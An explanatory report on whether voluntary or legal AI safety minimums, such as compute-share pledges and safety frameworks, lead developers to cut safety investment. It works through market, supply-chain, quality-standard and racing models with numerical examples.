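# Do voluntary safety minimums become ceilings on what AI developers invest in safety?

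## What it means for a safety minimum to become a ceiling

AI developers largely decide for themselves how much money, staff and computing power to put into making their models safe. Some have published a *safety minimum*, a level of safety spending or practice that they say they will not go below. A well-known example is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give safety research 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured. Many other minimums are lists of practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Developers and governments favor safety minimums as a way to keep competition from reducing safety work. The worry is that a minimum may also lead firms that were already doing more to do less.

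Suppose a developer spends 15 percent of its research budget on safety, and 8 percent then becomes the accepted norm, perhaps because several rivals announce it in the same month. The developer doesn't have to change, but its finance department can now point out that the company spends almost twice what the industry regards as responsible, and that the difference would pay for more *capability research* (work meant to make models more able rather than safer). Customers and regulators who use 8 percent as their standard may give no credit for spending above it. If the developer cuts back to 8 percent for these reasons, the minimum has acted as a ceiling. If it stays at 15 percent, the minimum has not held it back, and may have led firms that were spending less than 8 percent to spend more.

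Most of the proposed figures are higher than 8 percent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites OpenAI's pledge alongside a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that US law require developers to spend about 5 percent of computing power on safety at first and perhaps 25 percent later. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, posted on the forum LessWrong by ptd (2026), also asks for 25 percent. It bases the figure partly on nuclear power, where by ptd's account safety often makes up 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. That analogy gives no strong reason to stop at 25 percent, or to go that far. But once enough firms adopt a round number, people can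 start to judge every budget against it.

### Inputs, practices and the missing comparison

An *input commitment* is a promise of money, staff or *compute* (the computing power used to train, study and run AI models), while a *practice commitment* is a promise about how a developer will act. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes a common form of practice commitment, the if-then commitment. If a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified protections in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. The primer's main example is a model that could coach a malicious user through making a chemical or biological weapon. Developers gather these promises into a *safety framework*, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit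 that evaluates AI models, dates the first frameworks to September 2023 and records that sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul the following May.

Either kind of commitment can become a ceiling. A developer that would have secured a model well before it could help make a weapon may instead wait until the model reaches the capability named in its framework, or may drop tests that the framework doesn't list. These changes are harder to see than a budget cut because developers seldom publish lists of the tests they decided not to run.

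A *ceiling effect* occurs when a firm that would have exceeded the minimum does less than it otherwise would have because the minimum exists. If a developer that spends 6 percent on safety today would have raised that to 12, but settles at 8 because of the minimum, that is a ceiling effect even though its spending has gone up. The firm's spending doesn't have to fall all the way to the minimum. A firm that would have spent 15 percent but spends 11 because of a lower minimum also shows a ceiling effect.

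A firm's *private optimum* is the amount it would spend on safety if no minimum existed, and it need not be zero. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so the developer can charge them more for a safer one. If this is the only influence on safety spending, a minimum set below the private optimum should change nothing, because customers will still pay for the extra safety. For the minimum to become a ceiling, it would have to change something else, perhaps what outsiders reward or how people inside the firm see their duty. The second possibility is called *crowding out*, where an outside rule or reward weakens a person's or firm's own motive to do more.

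### Four responses to a minimum

Firms below the minimum may rise to it, partly to avoid legal liability. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do, so a voluntary practice that is common and well regarded can become the standard for everyone. A developer that spends 2 percent on safety in an industry where 8 percent is normal could therefore face a lawsuit.

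The same legal reasoning can give firms above the minimum a motive to drop to it. If 8 percent is what a careful company spends, lawyers at a firm spending 15 percent may conclude that the extra seven points give it no added protection in court. How often firms reason this way is an empirical question.

Firms may also ignore the minimum. If a firm misses a minimum it announced itself, the result is a *shortfall*. This is a different failure from a ceiling effect and needs a different remedy, since raising the minimum does little when the firm has already missed a lower one.

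Lastly, rivals may compete to exceed the minimum, which AI companies often call a "race to the top". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has described how this might work through hiring. In his account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is Amodei's own recollection, and his strategy depends on its being true. It also describes more interest in the practice, which may not lead to more spending. thezvi likes the mechanism but cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice whether or not it influenced them.

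### Four firms and one average

Suppose four firms of equal size spend 2, 5, 10 and 15 percent of their research budgets on safety, an average of 8 percent. Someone then announces a minimum of 8 percent.

| What happens | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four ignore the minimum | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Only the low firms move | 8 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 10.25 |
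| All four move to the minimum | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Only the high firms move | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5.75 |
| Low firms comply, high firms outbid each other | 8 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 11.5 |

A researcher who saw only the averages could not tell whether every firm ignored the minimum or A and B obeyed it while C and D treated it as a ceiling, because the average is 8 in both cases. A ceiling effect can also occur while the average rises. If A and B climb to 8 while C falls to 9 and D to 11, the average rises to 9 even though the ceiling effect has lowered investment by the two most careful firms, C by one percentage point and D by four.

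The effect on total safety spending also depends on which firms are largest. If D's budget is five times as large as each of the others, the four firms together start out spending 11.5 percent of their combined budget on safety, and a move to 8 percent by all of them cuts the industry's safety spending by almost a third. If A has the large budget instead, the same move raises the combined share from 5 percent to 8 percent.

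### How to tell a ceiling effect from its lookalikes

The first step is to compare each firm's spending before and after the announcement. This distinguishes the rows of the table, but it does not establish cause. D's spending might have fallen from 15 to 8 because its investors lost patience, which could have happened in any year.

A second test looks for *bunching*, an unusual concentration of firms at or just above the minimum. Tax economists look for the same pattern among taxpayers around the incomes at which a tax rate changes. They estimate what the distribution would look like without the threshold and compare it with the real one. Bunching at 8 percent suggests that the minimum led some firms to change their investment. Firms that raised their investment to the minimum leave a gap just below it, while firms that cut their investment to the minimum leave fewer firms in the range above.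 The method needs many firms, though, and only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. It also misses a firm that falls from 15 percent to 11, because that firm does not end up near the minimum.

Finding a firm at exactly 8 percent is therefore weak evidence of how the minimum affected it. The firm may be A, which would have spent 2 percent without the minimum and quadrupled its spending to meet it. It may be D, which cut its spending to 8 percent. Or it may be a firm that would have chosen 8 percent anyway. This last case is especially likely if the firm wrote the minimum itself, because a firm can most easily promise what it already plans to spend.

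A comparison group of similar firms that the minimum does not cover would settle the matter. Suppose D drops from 15 to 10 percent after the announcement, while comparable firms outside the scheme drop from 14 to 11 over the same months because every developer is spending more on training. D would probably have lost three of its five points anyway, and the minimum can account for the other two.

This test is hard to run for AI. Leading developers compete directly, so a minimum that changes what one of them does also affects its rivals, including those that never signed. Some agreements cover nearly all the relevant firms at once, leaving no comparison group. Differences in timing help somewhat, since a few companies published safety frameworks well before others. But those companies chose to publish early, presumably because they cared more about safety or expected more credit for it, so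 their spending might have followed a different path even without the frameworks.

### What a share leaves out

All the percentages so far are *safety shares*, meaning safety resources divided by some stated total. A developer's share depends on which total is used and what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of how a developer might use its compute: 64 percent on capability research and development, 4 percent on research and development with little effect on capabilities, 4 percent on classifiers that watch for misuse, and the rest serving customers or idle. If the second item is treated as safety research, the safety share is 4 percent of all compute but nearly 6 percent of research compute. If the classifiers also count as safety, the share is 8 percent of all compute, or 11 percent of research and classifiers combined.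 The same company could therefore fail, just meet or comfortably exceed an 8 percent minimum without changing what it does. Real disclosures vary in the same way. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that Anthropic gave safety shares of about 6 and 12 percent for the same week, depending on which research it counted.

A developer's safety share can also fall while the amount of compute used for safety grows. Gan assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share supports twice as much safety research after six months. If the developer in the opening example cuts its safety share from 15 to 8 percent while its compute doubles, it ends up with slightly more safety compute than before. Whether this is a retreat depends on whether the need for safety work grows with the size of the models, and few people in the field expect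 that need to stay constant.

The share a developer reports also depends on what counts as safety work in the numerator. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. It suggests an opening minimum of about 5 percent, deliberately low enough that little harm would follow if developers in effect spent all of it on capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) counts doubtful cases as capability work. A developer free to choose its own definition would have reason to count them as safety work, and could then meet a minimum by relabeling projects.

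Even an honest and well-defined share measures effort, which is only loosely tied to safety. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later danger, so compute spent early protects more than the same compute spent late. Two developers could therefore both average 8 percent and finish with quite different risks. The distribution across firms matters too. If the main danger is an accident at the least careful company, four firms at 8 percent may well be safer than firms at 2, 5, 10 and 15 percent, and a ceiling effect would be tolerable in exchange for raising the lowest shares. If safety depends more on discoveries that one well-funded team makes and everybody then uses, the cut at the firm that had spent 15 percent could outweigh the increases at the firms that had spent least.

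### Who sets the minimum

A firm can set a safety minimum for itself, an industry can agree on one, or a law can impose one. The evidence on ceiling effects comes from all three settings, and a result from one does not necessarily hold in the others.

A firm that sets its own minimum chooses the level and can withdraw it. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments, urges companies to announce good practices as well as follow them, partly because other companies may then copy them. For steps that would put a company at a disadvantage if it acted alone, the site suggests promising to act once all the other leading developers give assurance that they will too. Voluntary commitments may not last, however. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recalls a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard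 such policies once they became inconvenient. A cautious firm will also promise less than it expects to do, because breaking a promise would embarrass it. Self-set minimums should thus tend to be below the private optimum, which leaves room for a ceiling effect if something triggers one.

An agreed minimum has to be one that every party will sign. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes eight voluntary commitments, ranging from product safety to public reporting, that the White House secured in 2023 from a group that grew to fifteen companies. The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the reports. It carries no penalties, according to National Law Review's *Trump's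 AI Accord*. A commentary in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already did all of this. If so, the accord would in principle make a good test, because no firm would have to do more to meet it, and any movement toward it would be downward and would point to a ceiling effect. In practice, the accord's wording makes this difficult to test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects that the companies only "believe" they "should" take these steps, which nobody can falsify.

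Antitrust law may also give companies a reason to agree on low safety minimums. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that US antitrust law may treat a joint promise to slow capability development as a deal to restrict output. A joint safety minimum might be treated the same way if it were high enough to take resources from capability research.

A legal minimum is harder to ignore, since a regulator can inspect and punish. It can follow best practice instead of being a fixed number. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, as METR (2025) notes in a guide to writing one. Companies sign the code voluntarily, but it helps them show compliance with binding law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI obliges large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which gives some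 legal force to a document the company wrote for itself. Under a fixed minimum of 8 percent, the firm at 15 percent can stop improving and still comply. A standard that follows best practice gives it less room to stop, because a rival's improvement may raise the requirement for everyone. But such a standard also gives the leading firm a motive to hold back, or at least to keep quiet about its advances, if each one it publishes later becomes an obligation.

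## Market models of firms facing a safety minimum

Suppose a firm has no rivals or partners. It earns r dollars from each unit of safety and pays cs² dollars for s units, so each unit costs more than the last. Its profit from safety, rs − cs², is highest at s* = r/(2c), its private optimum. If a regulator enforces a minimum m below s*, the firm still chooses s*, because its profit there hasn't changed. If m is above s*, the firm provides exactly m, because profit falls as safety rises past s*. The firm therefore provides the larger of m and s*, unless the minimum is so high that it would rather close.

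For the four firms that spend 2, 5, 10 and 15 percent on safety, an enforced minimum of 8 percent therefore produces 8, 8, 10 and 15. The two careful firms don't move, and that part of the result doesn't depend on the shape of the cost curve. Taking away options that a firm had already rejected can't change which of the remaining ones is best. For the firm at 15 percent to cut back, the minimum has to change what the firm earns from spending more than 8 percent. It could do that through a partner, through rivals, or through the customers and officials who judge the firm. (It could also change what managers want, which is crowding out, but market models usually take motives as given.)

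An unenforced pledge has even less effect on a lone firm. If breaking the pledge has no consequences, the firm spends s* regardless of what it pledged. If breaking it damages the firm's reputation, the firm complies only when that damage exceeds the profit it gives up by moving from s* to m, which is c(m − s*)². With c = 1 and s* = 10, honoring a pledge of 12 costs the firm 4 in profit, and honoring a pledge of 20 costs 100. The firm is therefore much more likely to fall short of an ambitious pledge than a modest one. A pledge below 10 has no effect, because the firm would spend 10 anyway.

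### Relying on a partner

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts the model to one use, such as medical screening. The two first agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, g, and the specialist raises it to a final level, s. If either walks away, neither earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on safety.

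Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of final safety, always split equally between the developer and the specialist, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds g and final safety is s, the developer earns s − g² and the specialist earns s − (s − g)². The specialist moves last. Its profit peaks where 1 − 2(s − g) = 0, so it adds 0.5 to whatever it receives. The developer foresees this and expects to earn g + 0.5 − g², which peaks at g = 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each party earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

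Now a regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to reach a final level of m, with penalties so strict that it never sells below m. The developer can now contribute nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. For any m from 0.5 to 1.0, the specialist would bring the product to exactly m, since it would still earn m − m², which is not negative in that range. The developer would earn m at no cost, compared with 0.75 if it carries on as before, so it stops investing once m passes 0.75.

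| Minimum on the specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

When the minimum, m, is between 0.75 and 1.0, safety falls to exactly m, so a lower minimum in that range reduces safety more. When m is modestly above 1.0, the product ends up safer than it was without regulation. The specialist would lose money if it did all the safety work, so the developer contributes m − √m, just enough to keep the specialist in business.

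Laufer and colleagues prove that the result holds beyond these numbers. With quadratic costs, and any division that gives both parties some of the revenue, some minimum slightly below the unregulated level lowers safety when it applies only to the specialist. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer takes a larger share. The problem can still occur when the parties choose the division after they learn of the minimum. In a numerical example with three specialists, where performance also raises revenue, a minimum on the specialists lowers safety in two of the three uses and lowers total safety. In the simulations, however, a developer subject to a minimum may exceed it when work on safety makes work on performance cheaper. Some AI safety research does make models more useful, so a developer has its own reasons to continue it.

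Setting a minimum for both parties can remove the problem. In the worked example, if the developer must reach 0.6 and the specialist 1.2, each adds 0.6 and earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84, more than the 0.75 they earned without regulation. A verbal agreement couldn't have produced this outcome, because once the developer had delivered 0.6, the specialist would have done better to stop at 1.1. Enforcement protects each party from the other cutting its contribution to save money. Even a low minimum for the developer can help. If the specialist's minimum is 0.8, requiring just 0.25 from the developer makes it return to 0.5, since the most it can now earn by relying on the specialist to make up the difference is 0.8 − 0.0625, slightly less than 0.75.

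A minimum that is only a promise may not lead the developer to cut back. Suppose the specialist pledges 0.9 with no penalty for falling short, and the developer responds by contributing nothing. The specialist would earn 0.09 by keeping its word and 0.25 by stopping at 0.5. The developer should expect it to stop at 0.5, and therefore keeps investing. The developer would still contribute nothing if it saw a better than 62.5 percent chance of the specialist honoring the pledge, perhaps because the specialist has a reputation to protect. But the firm that cuts back here is the one that didn't make the pledge. The developer's own pledge has no such effect in this model, because the specialist adds 0.5 regardless. For frontier AI, the greater danger is that developers will invest less in safety because someone else has promised to catch what they miss, such as a cloud company that says it will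 screen users.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a similar supply chain and finds that a safety minimum doesn't backfire. In this model, the firms that pay the provider for access and bear the cost of accidents can do further safety training themselves. Each firm has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If the target is 10 and the provider supplies 4, the firm adds 6. An enforced minimum of 8 on the finished product then changes nothing. With a minimum of 12, the provider does at least as much as before and the firms make up the rest, although a very strict minimum may lead the firms to stop using the provider's model.

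Two assumptions account for most of the difference. In the first model, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety, so without a minimum, final safety would drop from 1.0 to 0.5 when the developer withdraws. The minimum makes that drop smaller. In the second model, the firms restore the target themselves, because each unit of safety training costs them the same however much they do. A minimum below the target never binds, so the provider can't rely on it. The parties in the first model also agree on how to split revenue before the developer invests, whereas those in the second bargain over fees afterward. If the provider in the second model does less safety work, its customers have to spend more on safety, so they pay it less for access.

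Which version fits depends on the kind of risk. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice can collect examples and retrain it, much as in the second model. But the agency can't stop thieves from copying the underlying AI model from the developer's servers, so a minimum placed on the agency wouldn't help. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of many frontier pledges. Its reassuring result therefore applies to ordinary product failures under an enforced legal minimum, and does not extend to unenforced promises to guard against disasters.

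Competition has mixed effects in that model. When more firms buy access, the provider invests more because each improvement benefits more customers. But each customer earns less and has less to gain from avoiding accidents, so its own target falls. With few customers, the second effect can outweigh the first. According to the paper's less formal argument, adding rival providers mainly lowers fees and leaves safety investment unchanged. These results apply to competition for paying customers, though. Developers have different incentives in a contest where being first wins a prize.

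### Responding to a rival that improves

Economists have long studied minimum standards for product quality. In the usual model, two firms first choose their quality levels and then compete for buyers. The buyers all agree on which product is better but differ in how much they will pay for the difference. The firms deliberately choose different quality levels because similar products would lead to a price war.

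*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) shows that when firms compete on price, a minimum that forces the weaker firm to improve can also raise the quality of a firm that already met it. The weaker firm's improvement makes the products closer substitutes, which intensifies price competition. The better firm then raises its own quality to restore some of the gap. This is the opposite of a ceiling effect, and it doesn't depend on the firm's conscience or reputation.

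Quality in that model is a fixed cost, like research. Some safety measures, such as a classifier that checks each query, instead add a cost to every sale. *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) studies such costs. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) surveys this work and reports that a minimum can then widen the gap between the products and reduce total surplus. Some buyers lose, but again the better firm doesn't treat the minimum as a ceiling.

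The better firm barely responds to the minimum when firms compete on quantity, choosing how much to produce and letting the price adjust. Napel and Oldehaver calculate that it raises its quality by at most 0.055 units for each unit its rival is forced to add. On a scale where the firms start at 12.6 and 4.5, a minimum of 8 raises the weaker firm's quality by 3.5 and the better firm's by less than 0.2. Quantity competition is less intense than price competition, so the firms have less need to differ in quality. This model may describe part of the AI industry, since quantities can represent capacity that firms build before they compete on price, and AI developers have to arrange data centers well in advance.

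Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that when two firms compete on quantity, a mild minimum leads the higher-quality firm to raise its quality slightly, so the result is not evidence of a ceiling. The minimum does reduce total welfare, the sum of firms' profits and buyers' benefits. Both firms earn less, and some buyers drop out of the market.

A ceiling effect appears when buyers care about something besides quality. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella 2003) models two firms that set their own prices and sell different brands, each preferred by some buyers. One firm can improve quality at lower cost, so it makes the higher-quality product. On the scale Garella uses, its best choice of quality is always two-thirds of its market share, because the return on an improvement grows with the number of customers. A minimum that improves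 the weaker product takes customers away from the higher-quality firm, which then cuts its own quality.

In these equations, the better firm can cut quality by enough to lower the market average. Suppose brand loyalty is weak (0.25 in Garella's notation) and quality costs the weaker firm twice as much as the better one. The better firm starts with 83 percent of the market and a quality of 0.56, against 0.06 for its rival. A minimum of 0.10 reduces the better firm's share to 78 percent and its quality to 0.52. Average quality, weighted by sales, falls from 0.47 to 0.43 even though the worst product improves. With stronger brand loyalty, the better firm responds less and the average can rise. Farzin and Akao (2013), in *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, likewise find that a minimum between the two firms' levels leads the lower-cost firm to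 reduce quality.

Adding a third firm can also reverse the standard result. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, describes a 1998 model by Scarpa in which three firms compete on price. A minimum standard forces the lowest-quality firm to improve, and the middle firm raises its quality to stay distinct. Competition then becomes so strong that the top firm lowers its quality to save money. When firms compete on quantity instead, Pezzino finds that the top firm raises its quality and the middle firm lowers its quality, each by only about 0.01 for each unit added at the bottom.

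In these models, a ceiling effect therefore depends more on whether the quality gap is the firms' main protection from a price war than on whether they compete on price or quantity. If it is, the better firm has reason to restore the gap. If customers are loyal for other reasons, or a third firm's quality falls between the other two, the better firm may save its money. Frontier AI has more than two developers, and customers choose among them for many reasons besides safety, so a ceiling effect is at least plausible. Its size is much harder to guess, because modest changes in the assumptions take it from negligible to substantial.

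None of these responses requires a law. The better firm reacts to its rival's actual quality, whether a regulator or a voluntary pledge raised it. If the weaker firm breaks the pledge or already met it, the better firm has nothing to react to. The responses also require buyers to notice the quality and pay for it. Business customers may pay for a model that doesn't leak their data, but they have less reason to pay for one that is harder for strangers to turn into a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

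A pledge can also influence a later law. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998), in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, find that if a high-quality firm can commit to a quality level before regulators act, regulators set a weaker minimum and welfare falls. The weaker minimum applies to every firm, even if the one that made the commitment keeps it. The commitment in the model is binding, however, and regulators may give less weight to a pledge that a developer can withdraw.

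### When outsiders see only a pass

Most of these models assume that buyers know how good each product is. People judging an AI developer usually don't, and may rely on whether it has met some recognized standard. Suppose customers pay 10 for each unit of safety they believe a product has, and providing s units costs the firm s²/2. If customers can see s, the firm's profit is 10s − s²/2, which reaches its maximum of 50 at s = 10. Now suppose customers see only whether the product has passed a test that requires 6 units, and assume that a product that passes has 6. The firm now earns 60 − 50 = 10 if it stays at 10 units and 60 − 18 = 42 if it drops to 6, so it lowers its safety to the minimum.

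Whether this counts as a ceiling effect depends on what customers saw before the label existed. If they saw the exact safety level and now look only at the label, the label has lowered safety from 10 to 6. If they saw nothing, the firm had no reason to spend anything on safety, and the label has raised it from zero to 6.

Finer grades can restore some of the lost reward if the next grade is close enough to be worth reaching. With a second grade at 9, the firm earns 90 − 40.5 = 49.5 by reaching it, compared with 42 by staying at 6, so it moves up. With the second grade at 12, it earns 48 by reaching it, so it still moves up, and to a higher level than it would choose if customers could see everything. With the second grade at 17, it would earn only 25.5 by reaching it, so it would stay at 6.

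The firm also invests more in safety if some customers can see its exact safety level, not just the label. If 80 percent can, each unit above the pass mark brings in 8 instead of 10, and the firm chooses a level of 8. This is still a ceiling effect, though it wouldn't show up as bunching at the pass mark of 6. If fewer than 60 percent can see the exact level, the firm drops to the pass mark.

The firm could solve the problem by publishing its level. A firm at 10 gains from proving it, and once it does, customers will suspect that firms that don't publish have lower levels, which gives the next-best firm a reason to publish too. This works only if the proof is cheap to provide, believable and comparable across firms, and safety shares are hard to compare. Publishing detailed compute figures might also help the firm's rivals.

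Hayne Leland (1979) made an early case for minimums in markets where buyers can't observe quality. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009) model an extreme case, in which buyers of fruit and vegetables never learn who grew them. Each producer pays for its own quality but shares its reputation with all the others. In their model, a minimum improves welfare. So does a country-of-origin label, which raises quality and profits because fewer producers then share each reputation. Goods from countries with many exporters remain worse, since each exporter has less influence over how buyers see the group. AI customers generally know whose model they are using, so these results apply to developers only to the extent that people judge them together, for instance by treating every signatory of an accord as equally responsible.

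A minimum that every firm already exceeds can still affect quality if it changes what buyers believe. In one of Garella's examples, buyers are unsure about a new entrant. An enforced minimum lets them rule out the worst possibilities, so the entrant looks better. The established firm then lowers its quality, as it would against a stronger rival, while the entrant raises its own. In another example, buyers are unsure about two equally efficient firms, and a low minimum can lead both to raise their quality. Garella regards these results as rather special, and they don't give a general prediction of whether a change in beliefs will raise or lower quality.

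Of the three mechanisms, signalling applies most readily to an unenforced pledge, because it depends on what outsiders believe and reward. Signing the White House accord of September 2026 is close to a pass mark, since a company has either signed or not, while a self-chosen figure such as 20 percent of compute works more like a grade, because a rival can announce 25 percent. Ceiling effects are therefore more likely around a shared commitment than around one company's own number, at least until outsiders regard some number as enough.

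Whether a minimum becomes a ceiling also depends on how much outsiders can check. A ceiling effect is most likely when an auditor confirms that a developer has met its commitment and publishes nothing else. If nobody checks, a firm can get credit for meeting the minimum without doing so, and is more likely to fall short of it than to stop at it. If outsiders can see exactly how much each firm does, they can reward whatever exceeds the minimum.

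## Models of safety commitments in a race between developers

In the market models, extra safety work costs a firm money. In a race it also takes time, because the staff and compute used for testing could have gone into finishing sooner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why lost time can matter so much. The first developer to reach a new level of capability can sign up customers who later find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce hardware and researchers before its rivals do. Some of the harm from an unsafe system also falls on people who neither built nor bought it, and the developer may never have to pay for that harm. A developer's privately optimal level of safety work therefore depends on how hard its rivals are racing, and is probably lower than it would be without rivals.

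### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model of this problem. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A number e between 0 and 1 measures how much each team minds a rival's success. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a successful rival as bad as a disaster.

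Suppose n teams are racing and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, which each choose s = 0.5, and 80 percent with five, which each choose 0.2.

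The paper doesn't include a safety minimum, but its equations show what one would do. If a regulator enforced a minimum of 0.7 on two teams, both would choose exactly 0.7, because each would prefer to go lower. A minimum of 0.3 would change nothing with two teams, but with five it would make them choose more safety than they otherwise would. A developer that promises a modest level of safety when it has one serious competitor may therefore find the promise harder to keep once it has four.

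A commitment by one team can also make its rival more careful. If one of two teams commits to a safety level of 0.7, the other team's best response is to raise its own from 0.5 to about 0.62. The uncommitted team now wins more often, so an accident would more often destroy a prize it would otherwise have won. The committed team also benefits, because its chance of completing a successful project rises from 25 to 30 percent. But once its rival has moved to 0.62, the committed team could do slightly better by lowering its safety to 0.57, and a rival that expects this has less reason to raise its own safety.

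Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another, so it may as well try to win.

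All firms move faster when each has more to spend, but this raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of that critical number of firms and lowers it on the other. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an article about the research, explains that with fewer firms, more resources may let each one work on safety alongside capability. It adds that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer can increase safety by discouraging its competitors from taking risks.

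### Pledges with and without a penalty

A commitment is credible only if something stops the developer from breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this with two developers racing through about 100 steps of work toward a prize of 10,000, which they split if they finish together. At each step, a safe developer pays 1 and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. They also share market income of 4 at each step, in proportion to their speeds. If an unsafe developer wins, it loses everything with some probability.

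With a 60 percent chance of disaster, a developer's average payoff per step is as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Both developers would rather earn 51 than 31, yet each earns more by being unsafe whatever the other does. At these speeds, Han and colleagues find that individual and collective interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, they count unsafe development as the better collective outcome. But their payoffs include only the developers' gains and losses, so harm to the public could make safe development better even at those lower risks.

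The model then lets developers pledge to be safe. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. Developers can follow any of five strategies.

| Strategy | Makes the pledge? | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Honest pledger | Yes | Safe if the rival also pledges, otherwise unsafe |
| Enforcer | Yes | Same as an honest pledger, but punishes a rival that breaks its pledge |
| False pledger | Yes | Always unsafe |
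| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe non-signer | No | Always safe |

The penalty for breaking a pledge is a loss of speed. If the penalty is 1, a false pledger slows from 1.5 to 0.5. Punishing a rival can also slow the enforcer. An enforcer that gives up 0.3 still moves at 0.7 and beats the cheater, but one that gives up 1 stops. This helps explain why false pledgers can survive in the simulations when punishing them slows the enforcer a lot. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, so that the honest developer loses no speed. Han and colleagues also suggest damaging a cheater's public reputation.

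Developers in the simulations tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. When disaster is unlikely, most take risks openly. When it is very likely, most act safely without a pledge because caution already earns more. Enforcers are most common at intermediate risk, in the lower part of the range where individual and collective interests conflict. Pledging therefore spreads where developers are tempted to be unsafe and the penalty is strong enough to remove that temptation. A weaker penalty of 0.5 produces less safety in that range because it slows a false pledger only to the speed of a safe developer, and the false pledger still avoids the cost of being safe.

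Without a penalty for breaking them, however, pledges in this model can produce only temporary periods of safe behavior. With a 60 percent chance of disaster, and ignoring the small cost of pledging, a false pledger paired with an honest one earns 61, while the honest one earns 0.6. Each would earn 51 if both kept the pledge. False pledgers therefore displace honest ones. Open risk-takers then do just as well as false pledgers and save the cost of pledging. Honest pledgers can return among open risk-takers, because they act safely only with each other, but false pledgers can then exploit them again.

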